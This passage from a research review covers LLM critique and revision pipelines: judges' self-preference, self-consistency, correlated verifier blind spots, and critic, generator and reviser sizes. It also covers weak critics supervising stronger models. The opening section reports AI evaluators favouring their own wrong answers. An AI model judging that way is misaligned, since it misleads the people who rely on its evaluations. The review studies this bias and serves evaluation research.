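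|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.7% | 93.5% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.8% | 95.2% | 59.5% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 90.6% | 97.7% | 71.0% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.4% | 97.3% | 86.2% | 53.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.9% | 76.1% | 29.5% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.2% | 96.6% | 34.3% | 20.0% |

The large models mostly preferred their own answers because those answers were right. When their answers were wrong, though, they still preferred them more often than smaller models preferred theirs. Chen and colleagues regard this as a safety concern.

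That second trend is weaker than it looks from the averages. Weak models rarely solve a problem that Qwen2.5-72B fails, so its average of 86.2% probably rests on very few cases. Its rate was exactly 100% against five of the seven opponents. GPT-4o, a much stronger opponent, provides more of these cases, and the rate against it doesn't rise steadily with size. On general knowledge questions, the rate against GPT-4o fell from 58.7% for Qwen2.5-3B to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B, although the average over all opponents rose from 53.7% to 73.5%. The results for the two Llama models and the larger Qwen models also show that family can matter more than size. The published shares can't all come from the same way of counting ties, so each column is best read on its own.

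These evaluators had to give their verdicts without reasoning first. When Qwen2.5-32B was allowed to reason, it preferred its own wrong mathematics answer in 56.2% of cases, down from 71.0%. The rate was 34.6% for a reasoning model built on a Qwen model of the same size. For Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning before the verdict lowered the rate from 56.9% to 19.3%.

An evaluator that can't solve a problem may pick the wrong answer about half the time, whoever wrote it, so choosing its own wrong answer doesn't always show self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated the experiments of four well-known papers on self-preference and added a control group of matched answers to account for this. The evaluators' uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the reported results were no longer statistically significant, though some evidence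 of bias remained.

The choice of measure can reverse the result. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers from November, every judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges ranked it. Terra, one of two GPT judges on the panel, placed its own answer above 93.7% of competing answers. By raw scores, however, Terra appeared to be the judge most biased against itself, at −0.75 points. Raw scores mix self-preference with strictness, because a strict judge can give its own answer a low score and everyone else's a lower one.

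### Models that agree with themselves

A model that reviews its own work should at least apply the same standards when it writes and when it judges. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, June 2026) tested this with ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In each of 12 tests, a model wrote something meant to have a certain property, then judged whether the result had it. The study needed no answer key because it measured whether the model's judgment agreed with its writing, not whether either was correct.

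In two tests, the model had to alter a multiple-choice question so that a different option became correct, then answer the new question. In four, it had to write an answer with sound, faulty or incomplete reasoning. The other six concerned examples and properties of a concept. In one failure, Gemini 2.5 Pro described the six-yard line in a football stadium and listed its attributes, then answered that the line did not have all of them.

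The scores are adjusted for chance, so that 0 means agreement no better than guessing and 1 means perfect agreement. On a yes/no question, a score of 0.6 corresponds to agreement in 80% of cases. These are results for five of the tests:

| What the model had to write and then recognise | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A valid example of a concept | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
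| An invalid example | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| A list of true attributes | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| A list of true examples | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Properties that always hold | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

The models did worst with incomplete reasoning, where they averaged −0.08. They wrote explanations that were supposed to lack a key step, then recognised the gap slightly less often than they would have by guessing. They may have failed to spot the gap, or they may have written a complete explanation.

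Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared each model's self-agreement with how often it repeated medical mistakes that clinicians had confirmed as errors. Models that agreed with themselves more also made more of these mistakes, even after adjusting for medical exam scores. A 0.1 increase in self-agreement was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake. Within a single model, however, self-agreement on a medical concept didn't predict mistakes on that concept.

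The comparison therefore rests on ten models, and it is only just statistically significant when the analysis allows for this (p = 0.036). The link is also much weaker without the test of incomplete reasoning. The exam adjustment may not remove all differences in medical ability, because the average score was already 90%.

A tendency to answer "yes" may explain part of the result. In all four reasoning tests, "yes" counts as agreement, so a model that approved everything, including its own mistakes, would get full marks. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate this tendency from a consistent use of concepts. In either case, a model's approval of its own work is weak evidence that the work is right.

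### Repeated checks with shared blind spots

Keeping only the answers that pass several checks works well if the verifier's mistakes are independent, as the earlier odds calculation showed. But if the verifier accepts certain wrong answers every time, repeating the check can't remove them.

Suppose a verifier checks 10,000 right and 10,000 wrong answers, and accepts every right answer and 30% of the wrong ones. If its checks are independent, each round removes 70% of the remaining wrong answers. Now suppose a second verifier has a blind spot, so that 2,000 of the wrong answers always pass, while each of the other 8,000 has a 12.5% chance of passing. This verifier also accepts 3,000 wrong answers in a single check, so the two can't be told apart after one round.

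| Checks passed | Wrong answers left, independent checks | Share right | Wrong answers left, shared blind spot | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 76.9% | 3,000 | 76.9% |
| 2 | 900 | 91.7% | 2,125 | 82.5% |
| 5 | 24 | 99.8% | 2,000 | 83.3% |

With the blind spot, the share of right answers can never pass 83.3%, no matter how many checks follow. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, gives the general limit. With *a* as the share of answers that are right before checking:

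highest possible share right = a / (a + (1 − a) × share of wrong answers that always pass)

Partial blind spots also make repeated checks less effective. In Han's main example, the average false acceptance rate is also 30%, but wrong answers vary gradually in how easily they pass. Five checks then give 95.3% right answers, compared with 99.8% if the checks were independent, so the remaining error rate is about 20 times higher. This happens because each round removes the errors that are easy to catch, leaving later rounds with mostly those the verifier tends to accept.

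More checks can lower the share of right answers among those that pass if the verifier also rejects right answers. In another of Han's examples, the verifier accepts an average of 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the chance of acceptance varies from answer to answer within both groups. The share of right answers among those that pass rises to 78.7% after five checks, then falls to 62.3% after 20. By then, most of the remaining wrong answers pass nearly every time, while each new check still rejects some right answers.

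Two checks per answer are enough to estimate how far the mistakes overlap. On a set of the generator's own wrong answers, let *p* be the share that a single check accepts:

correlation = (share accepted twice − p²) / (p × (1 − p))

The correlation is 0 for independent checks and 1 for checks that always agree. In the table with the blind spot, a single check accepts 30% and two checks both accept 21.25%, so the correlation is 0.58. Han advises users who find a high correlation to stop adding checks of the same kind and switch to another model family or another source of evidence. The theory has been tested only on simulated data and treats all checks as equally good, so it can't predict how much a particular switch would help. Lu and colleagues' results do suggest choosing a verifier whose answers differ from the generator's, provided it is capable enough to judge the generator's answers.

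## Which stage needs the larger model: writing, criticising or revising

A correction system can use different models to write, criticise and revise an answer. Large models cost more to run, so it helps to know which of the three jobs needs one. In *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (August 2026), Yang, Harris and colleagues tested this by changing the size of one model at a time.

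They call their study the first to examine model size stage by stage, but earlier work had already mixed models. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2025) used a search program to choose from ten models for each job: writing, criticising and revising. On a test of predicting a program's output, the chosen combination scored 95%, compared with 89% for the best single model doing all three jobs. The ten models differed in much more than size, though, so the result doesn't show which job needs a large one.

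### Changing one model at a time

Yang and colleagues used six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and four Gemma 3 models, from 1 to 27 billion. For each role (generator, critic and reviser), they tried every model size in a family while keeping the other two roles at the largest size. Every answer went through one round of criticism and revision, and the revised version always replaced the first one.

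The five tasks were scheduling meetings around a city, summarising news articles, solving logic puzzles, making programs run faster and writing the missing sentence of a short story. A meeting plan counts only if it meets every constraint. The table gives the difference between the best and worst score in each sweep, in percentage points except for the story sentences, which GPT-4 rated on a separate scale.

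| Task | Generator, Qwen | Generator, Gemma | Critic, Qwen | Critic, Gemma | Reviser, Qwen | Reviser, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting planning | 16.0 | 24.0 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 32.0 | 34.0 |
| News summaries | 10.0 | 25.1 | 8.0 | 6.3 | 23.4 | 16.8 |
| Logic puzzles | 8.7 | 27.6 | 3.9 | 5.8 | 13.4 | 17.5 |
| Code optimisation | 28.0 | 37.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 50.0 | 17.0 |
| Story sentences | 2.8 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 4.4 |

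The critic's size made the least difference in all ten comparisons. With Qwen models, the reviser's size mattered most on every task, but with Gemma models, the generator's size mattered most on three of the five. The smallest Qwen model is smaller than the smallest Gemma model, which may have widened the range for Qwen revisers.

The reviser influences the score directly because it writes the graded answer. A strong reviser can correct a poor first answer by solving the problem again, but a weak one can introduce errors into a good answer while rewriting it.

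### What a small critic misses

In one planning problem, Ronald is available from 9:30 to 11:30 and needs a 75-minute meeting, while Nancy is available from 11:15 to 12:00 and needs 30 minutes. The first plan schedules Ronald from 9:30 to 10:30 and Nancy from 10:50 to 11:20. The critic with 0.6 billion parameters flagged that Ronald's meeting lasts only 60 minutes. The critic with 32 billion parameters flagged this and also that Nancy's meeting starts before she is available.

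Fixing only the first error would not make the plan valid. If the reviser extends Ronald's meeting to 10:45 and keeps the 20-minute gap, Nancy's meeting runs from 11:05 to 11:35, which is still ten minutes too early, so the plan would score zero. A valid plan starts Nancy's meeting at 11:15, but a reviser given only the small critic's comment would have to make that correction unprompted.

Yang and colleagues scored samples of critiques by hand from 1 to 5, where 3 or more meant the critique was not misleading. On the logic puzzles, 70% of the large critic's critiques and 64% of the small critic's scored at least 3, a difference of three critiques in samples of 50. However, a critique that isn't misleading can still miss an error, as the schedule shows. The large critic's main advantage was finding more errors.

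To test whether critiques helped at all, the researchers also ran the system without a critic, so the reviser received only the task and the first answer. The table compares the benefit of adding the smallest Qwen critic with the range across all critic sizes.

| Task | Gain from smallest critic, average of generator sweep | Gain from smallest critic, average of reviser sweep | Range across critic sizes |
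|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting planning | 9.7 | 10.3 | 9.0 |
| News summaries | 4.6 | 5.2 | 8.0 |
| Logic puzzles | 8.0 | 7.9 | 3.9 |
| Code optimisation | 9.0 | 11.1 | 4.0 |
| Story sentences | 3.7 | 4.0 | 0.6 |

Even the smallest critic helped on every task. The comparison with the last column is rough because the gains are averages over different sets of systems, but on news summaries the choice of critic seems to have mattered at least as much as having the smallest one rather than none.

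The smallest critic might have helped only because any comment makes the reviser revise more carefully. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) includes a control for this, though on writing tasks and with a critic the researchers had trained. Qwen3-8B revised its own texts, which started with an average score of 72.3 out of 100. The score rose by 1.0 points with no critique, 1.0 with a general request for improvement, 0.6 with a critique of a different text and 2.8 with a critique of the right text. Most of the benefit of the right critique therefore came from its content.

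### How small revisers spoil good answers

Yang and colleagues kept the generator and critic at 32 billion parameters and tested six reviser sizes on five tasks. In 12 of these 30 combinations, the final answers scored lower than the first ones. This happened on all five tasks and with revisers of up to 8 billion parameters. It also happened in 8 of the 20 combinations with Gemma.

The researchers then inspected 50 cases in which the smallest reviser made an answer worse, while the largest one did better with the same answer and critique. In 41 of them, the critique was not misleading, but the small reviser changed correct parts of the answer while trying to apply it. In one logic puzzle, for example, the critique was correct and the large reviser made only the necessary changes, while the small one moved other items that were already in the right place. In the other nine cases, the critique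 was misleading, and the small reviser followed it while the large one did not. Because the large reviser did better in every case selected, the sample can't show how often large revisers make the same mistakes.

The prompts may have encouraged needless changes. The worked examples for the critic and reviser always contain something to fix, and the planning prompt tells the reviser to correct the errors in the plan even when the plan is correct. The published generator prompts for planning and logic puzzles also use a faulty solution as their worked example. If the experiments used these prompts as published, the first answers may have been worse than necessary, which would make revision look more useful.

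Other studies also find that small revisers do more damage. In *CriticGen* (2026), models revised answers to meet a stated criterion. Revision made 27.4% of answers worse with Mistral-7B, 10.8% with Qwen2.5-7B and 4.3% with Qwen2.5-32B. These are shares of all answers, so they aren't harm rates. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B are about the same size, so size isn't the only influence. Special training reduced Qwen2.5-7B's figure to 6.7%.

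Small revisers also have trouble when they know exactly what is missing. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RefineBench*, gave models 1,000 difficult problems, each with a checklist of about ten requirements. After each attempt, the model learned which requirements it had failed to meet. These are the results for four reasoning models that DeepSeek built on Qwen models of different sizes:

| Reviser | Answers meeting every requirement at first | After four revisions |
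|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.5% | 22.7% |
| 7 billion | 2.7% | 44.8% |
| 14 billion | 5.8% | 53.2% |
| 32 billion | 6.2% | 57.6% |

The comments here come from the grading checklist, so the critic is effectively perfect, but the smallest reviser still failed more than three quarters of the problems. A larger model doesn't always do better, though. In the Llama 3.1 family, the 70-billion-parameter model reached 69.7%, while the 405-billion-parameter model reached 64.9%.

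### Is the critic's size really unimportant?

In the critic sweep, the reviser was always the largest model in its family. If such a reviser finds most errors without help, even a much better critic can add little. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how many errors a reviser finds alone. They had a model plant errors in 2,000 answers and write comments on them. Two revisers then tried to improve each answer with and without a comment.

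| Reviser | Errors fixed without a comment | Errors fixed with a comment |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |

Gemini fixed 86.3% of the errors without a critic, so a critic could have added at most 13.7 points. For Qwen3-8B, the limit was 57.3 points. A test with a strong reviser can therefore make critics of very different quality look alike. Because the errors were planted, the results probably overstate how well the revisers can correct errors without a critic.

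On other tasks, a strong reviser finds few of the problems without help. In *RefineBench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 29.5% to 31.3% when it had to find the problems itself, and to 94.7% when it was told which requirements it had missed. When Lee and colleagues revealed only half of the requirements, models met those but still struggled with the rest. Planted errors are probably easier to find because they are visible in the answer, while a missing requirement may not be. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen reviser also missed some problems on its own, since the smallest critic raised its planning score by almost ten points on average.

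Yang and colleagues partly addressed the objection by repeating the sweeps with the other two stages fixed at 14 billion and at 8 billion parameters. The critic's size again mattered least. But a reviser with 8 billion parameters is still much stronger than one with 0.6 billion, and the researchers didn't test the smallest revisers with critics of every size.

Kim and colleagues tested smaller revisers, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, on 1,000 writing tasks. In one set of comparisons, they replaced an 8-billion-parameter critic with a larger one and kept the same reviser. In another, they kept the larger critic's comments and replaced the reviser. Each figure is the change in how much revision improved the score, on a ten-point scale.

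| Model that wrote the first answer | Larger critic, same reviser | Larger reviser, same critique |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +0.06 | +0.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.09 | +0.31 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.13 | +0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.15 | +0.32 |

A larger reviser helped two to six times as much as a larger critic. This result supports the main conclusion well because it doesn't depend on a strong reviser. The smaller critic always had 8 billion parameters, so the result doesn't cover very small critics.

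One reason may be that a small reviser can't carry out a large critic's advice. For a story about martial arts, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen critic asked for local changes, such as a former rival and a stronger role for the mentor. The reviser, also with 8 billion parameters, made most of them. The 32-billion-parameter critic asked for a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax and the ending. A judge model rated this critique higher, but the reviser adopted only isolated pieces of it. Kim and colleagues chose this example because it shows the problem clearly, so it can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

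A small critic trained for the task can help more than a much larger one that wasn't. The critic behind the 2.8-point gain had 8 billion parameters and was rewarded in training when the reviser followed its critique and the criticised part of the text improved. A critic with 120 billion parameters and no such training produced a 1.5-point gain, only half a point more than revision without a critique.

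More informative comments can also help strong revisers a lot. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave three large Llama models up to ten attempts at the AIME 2024 problems. Detailed comments from a model that had the solutions raised final accuracy by 27 to 33 points compared with being told only that the answer was wrong. The models still solved fewer problems than they could have by making full use of the comments. Critics without the solutions usually can't offer comments this good, so a small benefit from larger critics may mean only that they found little more than smaller critics did.

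Two features of the Yang experiment may also have hidden differences between critics. First, each output was limited to 700 tokens, which left little room for a large critic to check a plan step by step and may have cut off some final answers. Second, the worked example for code optimisation contains a poor critique. The critique is about repeated counting, which only the original program did, while the revised program already counts all the values in one pass. Critics of any size that imitated this example would have commented on the wrong program. This could help explain the narrow ranges on that task, 4 points for Qwen and 5 for Gemma.

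The experiment also had only one round of revision. With more rounds, a large critic could catch errors the reviser had introduced, and a small one might keep suggesting changes to an answer that was already right. The results don't show which critic would benefit more from extra rounds.

The critic's size still changed the meeting-planning score by up to 9 points, or 45 of the 500 plans, which is more than half of the difference that the generator's size made. On news summaries, the size of the Qwen critic mattered almost as much as that of the generator, with ranges of 8 and 10 points. If one of the three models must be small, the evidence supports making it the critic, but a larger critic may still help.

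### Giving advice and making decisions

The critic in these experiments only gives advice. Every answer goes to the reviser, which can follow a comment, ignore it or fix an error that the critic missed. A verifier that decides which answers need revision has more power, because any answer it accepts is final. In such a system:

recovery rate = share of wrong answers rejected × share of those that revision repairs

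harm rate = share of right answers rejected × share of those that revision spoils

If a verifier accepts 80% of wrong answers, the recovery rate can't exceed 20%, even with a perfect reviser. A critic that misses the same 80% lowers recovery less if a strong reviser then reads the answers. A verifier's tendency to accept wrong answers can therefore greatly affect recovery even where a critic's size has little effect.

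An earlier study, *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2024), reached almost the opposite conclusion from Yang's, because its evaluator decided which answers to revise. The researchers trained Llama-2-13B to revise its own answers and paired it with different verifiers. On GSM8K, 62.8% of the first answers were wrong. A verifier trained from the same small model sent 19.0% of all answers to the reviser, and 10.8% of those were right after revision. GPT-4 sent 63.3%, and 15.6% of those were right after revision. The reviser therefore produced right answers to about 2% of all problems with the small verifier and 10% with GPT-4, though some of these answers may have been right before. The reviser was the same both times, and the researchers concluded that the verifier was limiting the system.

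In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) tested a similar system on 100 olympiad problems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 52 of them correctly. An evaluator then accepted each answer or rejected it with a critique, and Gemini revised only the rejected ones.

| Evaluator | Wrong answers rejected | Of these, repaired | Right answers rejected | Of these, spoiled | Final accuracy |
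|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 27 of 48 | 12 | 1 of 52 | 0 | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41 of 48 | 9 | 18 of 52 | 3 | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 48 | 0 | 0 of 52 | 0 | 52% |

Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems, accepted 46 of the 48 wrong answers, so no reviser could have raised the recovery rate above 4%. When Gemini judged its own answers, it rejected more wrong answers than any other evaluator, but it also rejected 18 right ones, a third of the total. When it revised, it returned 15 of those 18 unchanged, which made up for most of the mistaken rejections. If it had replaced all 18 with wrong answers, accuracy would have fallen to 43%.

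The experiment is small, and the difference between 64% and 58% could be due to chance. The evaluators also saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution. A usage limit cut off 16% of gpt-oss-20B's reviews, and these counted as acceptances, so that model may be better at finding errors than the table suggests.

Models often fail to correct a wrong answer even after rejecting it. Gemini repaired only 9 of the 41 wrong answers it had rejected. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) reports that after a model detected an error, the new answer was still wrong in 53% to 94% of cases, depending on the model and test.

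Advice has the opposite weakness, because a model can ignore correct advice. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of organising copies of gpt-oss-120B on 4,181 competition problems. In the first, a reviewer sent comments to the model that wrote the answers. In the second, three copies discussed a shared answer, and all had to approve it.

| | Separate reviewer | Joint approval |
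|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful critiques that changed the next answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Useful critiques that led to a repair | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Final accuracy | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The separate reviewer's warnings were more reliable but changed the answer much less often. Every model was the same size, so size can't explain the difference. Requiring everyone's approval probably helped, but the three copies also shared their whole discussion, so the experiment can't show how much each factor contributed.

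## Small critics reviewing stronger models' answers

A model that can't solve a problem may still notice that someone else's solution ignored one of the problem's conditions, so a weak model could help a stronger one by commenting on its answers. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, June 2026) tested this idea as a way to supervise models whose answers people and weaker models can no longer grade reliably. Commenting is easier than grading because the critic doesn't have to know the right answer or find every error, as long as its advice doesn't mislead. The size sweeps gave some grounds for optimism, since a small critic usually reduced a system's performance less than a small reviser did.

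### The gains with a weak critic

In the first pair of models, Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) commented on answers by Phi-4 (14 billion) to two tests, GPQA Diamond and IFEval. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. IFEval has 541 requests with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. In the second pair, Qwen3-1.7B commented on Qwen3-8B's answers to the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025, with reasoning mode on for both models. Working alone, with a single attempt, Qwen3-1.7B scored 40.00% on AIME and Qwen3-8B scored 71.67%.

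The strong model first answered the question. The weak model read the question and the answer and wrote a critique. The strong model then read all three texts and wrote a new answer, which always replaced the first. Jin and colleagues repeated this process up to 16 times per question, starting from a fresh answer each time.

The table gives pass@k for different numbers of attempts. Pass@k counts a question as solved if any of the first k final answers is right.

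| Test and method | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, strong model alone | 50.5% | 62.1% | 74.7% | 81.3% | 83.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, with weak critic | 52.0% | 66.7% | 77.3% | 86.4% | 90.4% |
| IFEval, strong model alone | 61.6% | 68.0% | 72.3% | 75.5% | 77.8% |
| IFEval, with weak critic | 72.1% | 79.7% | 84.6% | 88.1% | 90.8% |
| AIME, strong model alone | 71.7% | 81.7% | 81.7% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
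| AIME, with weak critic | 75.0% | 81.7% | 81.7% | 85.0% | 90.0% |

The weak critic clearly helped on IFEval, where accuracy on one attempt rose by 10.5 points. On AIME, the gain was tiny. With the critic, the strong model solved 45 problems instead of 43 on one attempt, and 54 instead of 52 with 16 attempts. With two or four attempts, the critic made no difference.

On GPQA Diamond, the gain grows from 1.5 points at one attempt to 6.6 at sixteen, but the larger figure is hard to interpret. Random guessing among four options would score 25% at pass@1 and 99% at pass@16. Anything that makes a model's answers more varied can therefore raise pass@16, even if no single answer becomes more likely to be right. Critiques may well have this effect, since each one gives the strong model a different text to respond to. A user would also need a way to identify the right answer among the sixteen to benefit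 from the higher pass@16.

The comparison also ignores differences in compute. Each chain with a critic takes two answers from the strong model, so eight chains use at least as much compute as sixteen plain answers. With eight chains against sixteen plain answers, the critic still scores higher on IFEval (88.1% against 77.8%) and GPQA Diamond (86.4% against 83.8%), but solves one fewer problem on AIME. With four chains against eight plain answers, it scores lower on GPQA Diamond too (77.3% against 81.3%). This is a strict test for the critic, because the plain method gets twice as many chances to be right.

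### How much comes from the comments

A second answer might be better simply because the model has had another try. For the Phi-4 models, Jin and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the critique by giving the strong model one critique to use with all k of its first answers. The "best" critique came from a chain in which revision had turned a wrong answer into a right one, the "worst" from a chain in which revision had turned a right answer into a wrong one, and the random one from any chain.

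| What the strong model received | GPQA, 1 attempt | GPQA, 4 | GPQA, 16 | IFEval, 1 attempt | IFEval, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh answers only) | 50.5% | 74.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% | 77.8% |
| A separate critique of each answer | 52.0% | 77.3% | 90.4% | 72.1% | 90.8% |
| The best critique | 51.5% | 80.3% | 92.4% | 73.8% | 90.9% |
| A random critique | 52.0% | 72.2% | 87.4% | 71.3% | 88.5% |
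| The worst critique | 51.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% | 68.3% | 88.0% |

On IFEval, a random critique, usually written about a different answer to the same request, preserves 92% of the gain at one attempt, and the worst critique preserves 64%. So the critique's precise content explains only a minor part of the improvement.

The experiment lacks its most important control, a condition in which the strong model revises without a critique. The "nothing" row shows fresh answers, so the difference between it and the other rows combines the effect of a critique with the effect of rereading the first answer. On IFEval, rereading alone could help a lot, because the model can check its answer against the instructions and find one it missed. The writing experiment by Kim and colleagues included this control, and revision without a critique produced about a third of the gain.

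On GPQA Diamond, the choice of critique matters more. At four attempts, the model solved 24 more questions with the best critique than with the worst. With the worst, it solved 13 fewer than with fresh answers, so a bad critique can evidently do harm. But using one random critique for all the revisions does worse than using separate critiques partly because it is likely to make the answers more alike, which lowers pass@k even if that critique is as good as any other.

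The researchers used the answer key to choose the "best" and "worst" critiques. On many questions no chain will have gone from right to wrong, so the "worst" critique may be an ordinary one, which would make bad advice look safer than it is. With a single chain there is only one critique to choose from, so the last four rows should agree at one attempt, but on IFEval they differ by up to 5.5 points. The one-attempt scores are probably averages over all 16 chains, with the critique chosen from the whole set.

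Because the best critique succeeded, Jin and colleagues conclude that good advice, such as pointing out a missing condition, carries over from one answer to another. A simpler possibility is that some of these critiques name the right option, which would help with any first answer to the same question.

Some evidence suggests that bad advice can mislead even strong models. *Opera* (2026) studies a critic that sends notes to coding agents while they work. Compared with weaker agents, stronger agents used the notes to solve more tasks they would otherwise have failed, but they also failed more often on tasks they would otherwise have solved. The proposed explanation is that stronger models act on feedback more readily, whether or not they need it. They also have more successes to lose, which could produce the same pattern.

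### Training the strong model to do without the critic

Jin and colleagues then tried to train the strong model to keep the benefit of the critiques without needing a critic. In each round of training, the strong model answers every question eight times, the weak model criticises the answers, and the strong model revises them. The researchers keep a critique only if the revised answer is right and the critique passes a separate check for relevance and usefulness.

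The strong model then learns from its own predictions. At each point in its original answer, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, once with the critique in its context and once without. Training moves the probabilities without the critique towards those with it, so that the model learns to write without a critique as it would have written with one. The next round starts with new answers, which contain different errors and receive new critiques.

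Phi-4's average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%, about two thirds of the improvement it had shown when it had access to the critiques. In a second experiment, Qwen3-4B learned from critiques by Qwen3-1.7B (both base models), and its average accuracy on 121 science questions rose from 38.2% to 42.7%.

The 42.7% score overstates the science gain because it is the highest of ten measurements on the same 121 questions. After the last round, the score was 39.3%, one point above the starting score. The best pass@8 score came in that last round, so no single version of the model achieved both reported gains. On IFEval, the improvement lasted to the end of training.

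It is also unclear how much the weak critic added. The filter needs the answer key to identify correct revisions, and anyone with the key could train the model on correct answers directly. The experiments don't compare against that approach or against training the model on revisions it made without a critique.

### Small critics with strong teachers

The idea that a small critic can help a larger model appeared earlier in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision* (2024). Xi, Yang and colleagues trained a critic with 3 billion parameters and paired it with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion. These models had learned to solve mathematics problems and to revise solutions in response to comments.

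The small critic helped models of every size. It helped more when the researchers used the answer key to give it only the wrong answers. The benefit almost disappeared for the larger models on GSM8K, where they make few mistakes, but even the largest model gained a good deal on the harder MATH problems.

GPT-4o, a much stronger model, wrote most of the 76,321 critiques used to train this small critic, and it was often given a correct solution or the location of the error. The researchers then had a model revise each faulty answer ten times and dropped the critiques that seldom led to a right answer. The result shows that a small model can learn to write useful critiques from a stronger model, not that a weak model can supervise a stronger one unaided.

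The critiques can also contain the solution. In one example, the question is how many positive integers x satisfy x² + 4x + 4 < 20. The first answer rewrites the condition as (x + 2)² < 16 and arrives at 5. The critic points out that the right-hand side should still be 20 and adds that the correct count is 2, so a reviser only has to copy that number.

Xi and colleagues also compared critics of different sizes, all commenting on answers by the same Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters.

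| Critic | GSM8K accuracy after revision | MATH accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 17.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 58.4% | 25.6% |
| Trained, 8 billion parameters | 63.3% | 24.3% |
| Trained, 70 billion parameters | 76.9% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 40.0% |

Here the larger of the two trained critics raised scores by almost 14 points more than the smaller one on GSM8K and 10 points more on MATH. The effect was far larger than in the size sweeps, probably because this reviser was weaker. On MATH, the 8-billion-parameter critic was hardly better than a model of the same size trained to correct itself, which scored 24.2%, but on GSM8K the critic was ahead by about three points.

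### Rewarding critics for the revisions they cause

Copying good critiques turns out to be a poor way to learn how to help. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained critics for competitive programming. They first had Qwen2.5-Coder, a model with 32 billion parameters, write critiques with access to the results of running each program, then trained it to write such critiques without that access. In a second stage, they rewarded the critic whenever its comment led to a program that passed all the tests. The same untrained model wrote and revised the programs throughout. Their published counts convert into recovery and harm rates:

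| Critic | Wrong programs recovered | Right programs spoiled | Accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.5% | 23% | 8.4% |
| After learning from examples | 3.8% | 38% | 8.4% |
| After being rewarded for revisions | 5.1% | 11% | 11.8% |

Accuracy before revision was 7.9%. Because so few programs were correct to begin with, the rates at which revision broke them are rough. Training on examples made the critic better at judging programs and more helpful with wrong ones, but it also led the reviser to break more correct ones, which cancelled out the gain. Training with rewards reduced this harm and further raised the share of wrong programs fixed. The trained critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger coding model, raising its accuracy by up to 23.5% of its original value over several rounds of revision.

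*RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) also found that a critic can judge mathematics answers well without helping much to correct them. After training on about 10,000 examples, a critic based on Qwen2.5-14B correctly judged 80.6% of answers to AIME 2025 problems, up from 51.8%. Yet its comments raised the accuracy of the revised answers only from 14.5% to 15.0%. The critic often reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning, and its suggestions tended to be vague or to repeat the question.

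The researchers therefore turned to reinforcement learning with two rewards:

reward = 1 for a right verdict + share of revised answers that are right

The second part of the reward counts only when the critic has correctly rejected a wrong answer. It is measured using eight revisions that the original model writes after each critique. Because sampling revisions takes a lot of compute, training started with only the first part and added the second later.

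| Training of the critic | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 14.4% | 13.7% | 45.8% |
| Examples only | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
| Then rewards for verdicts throughout | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| Then rewards for verdicts, later for revisions too | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

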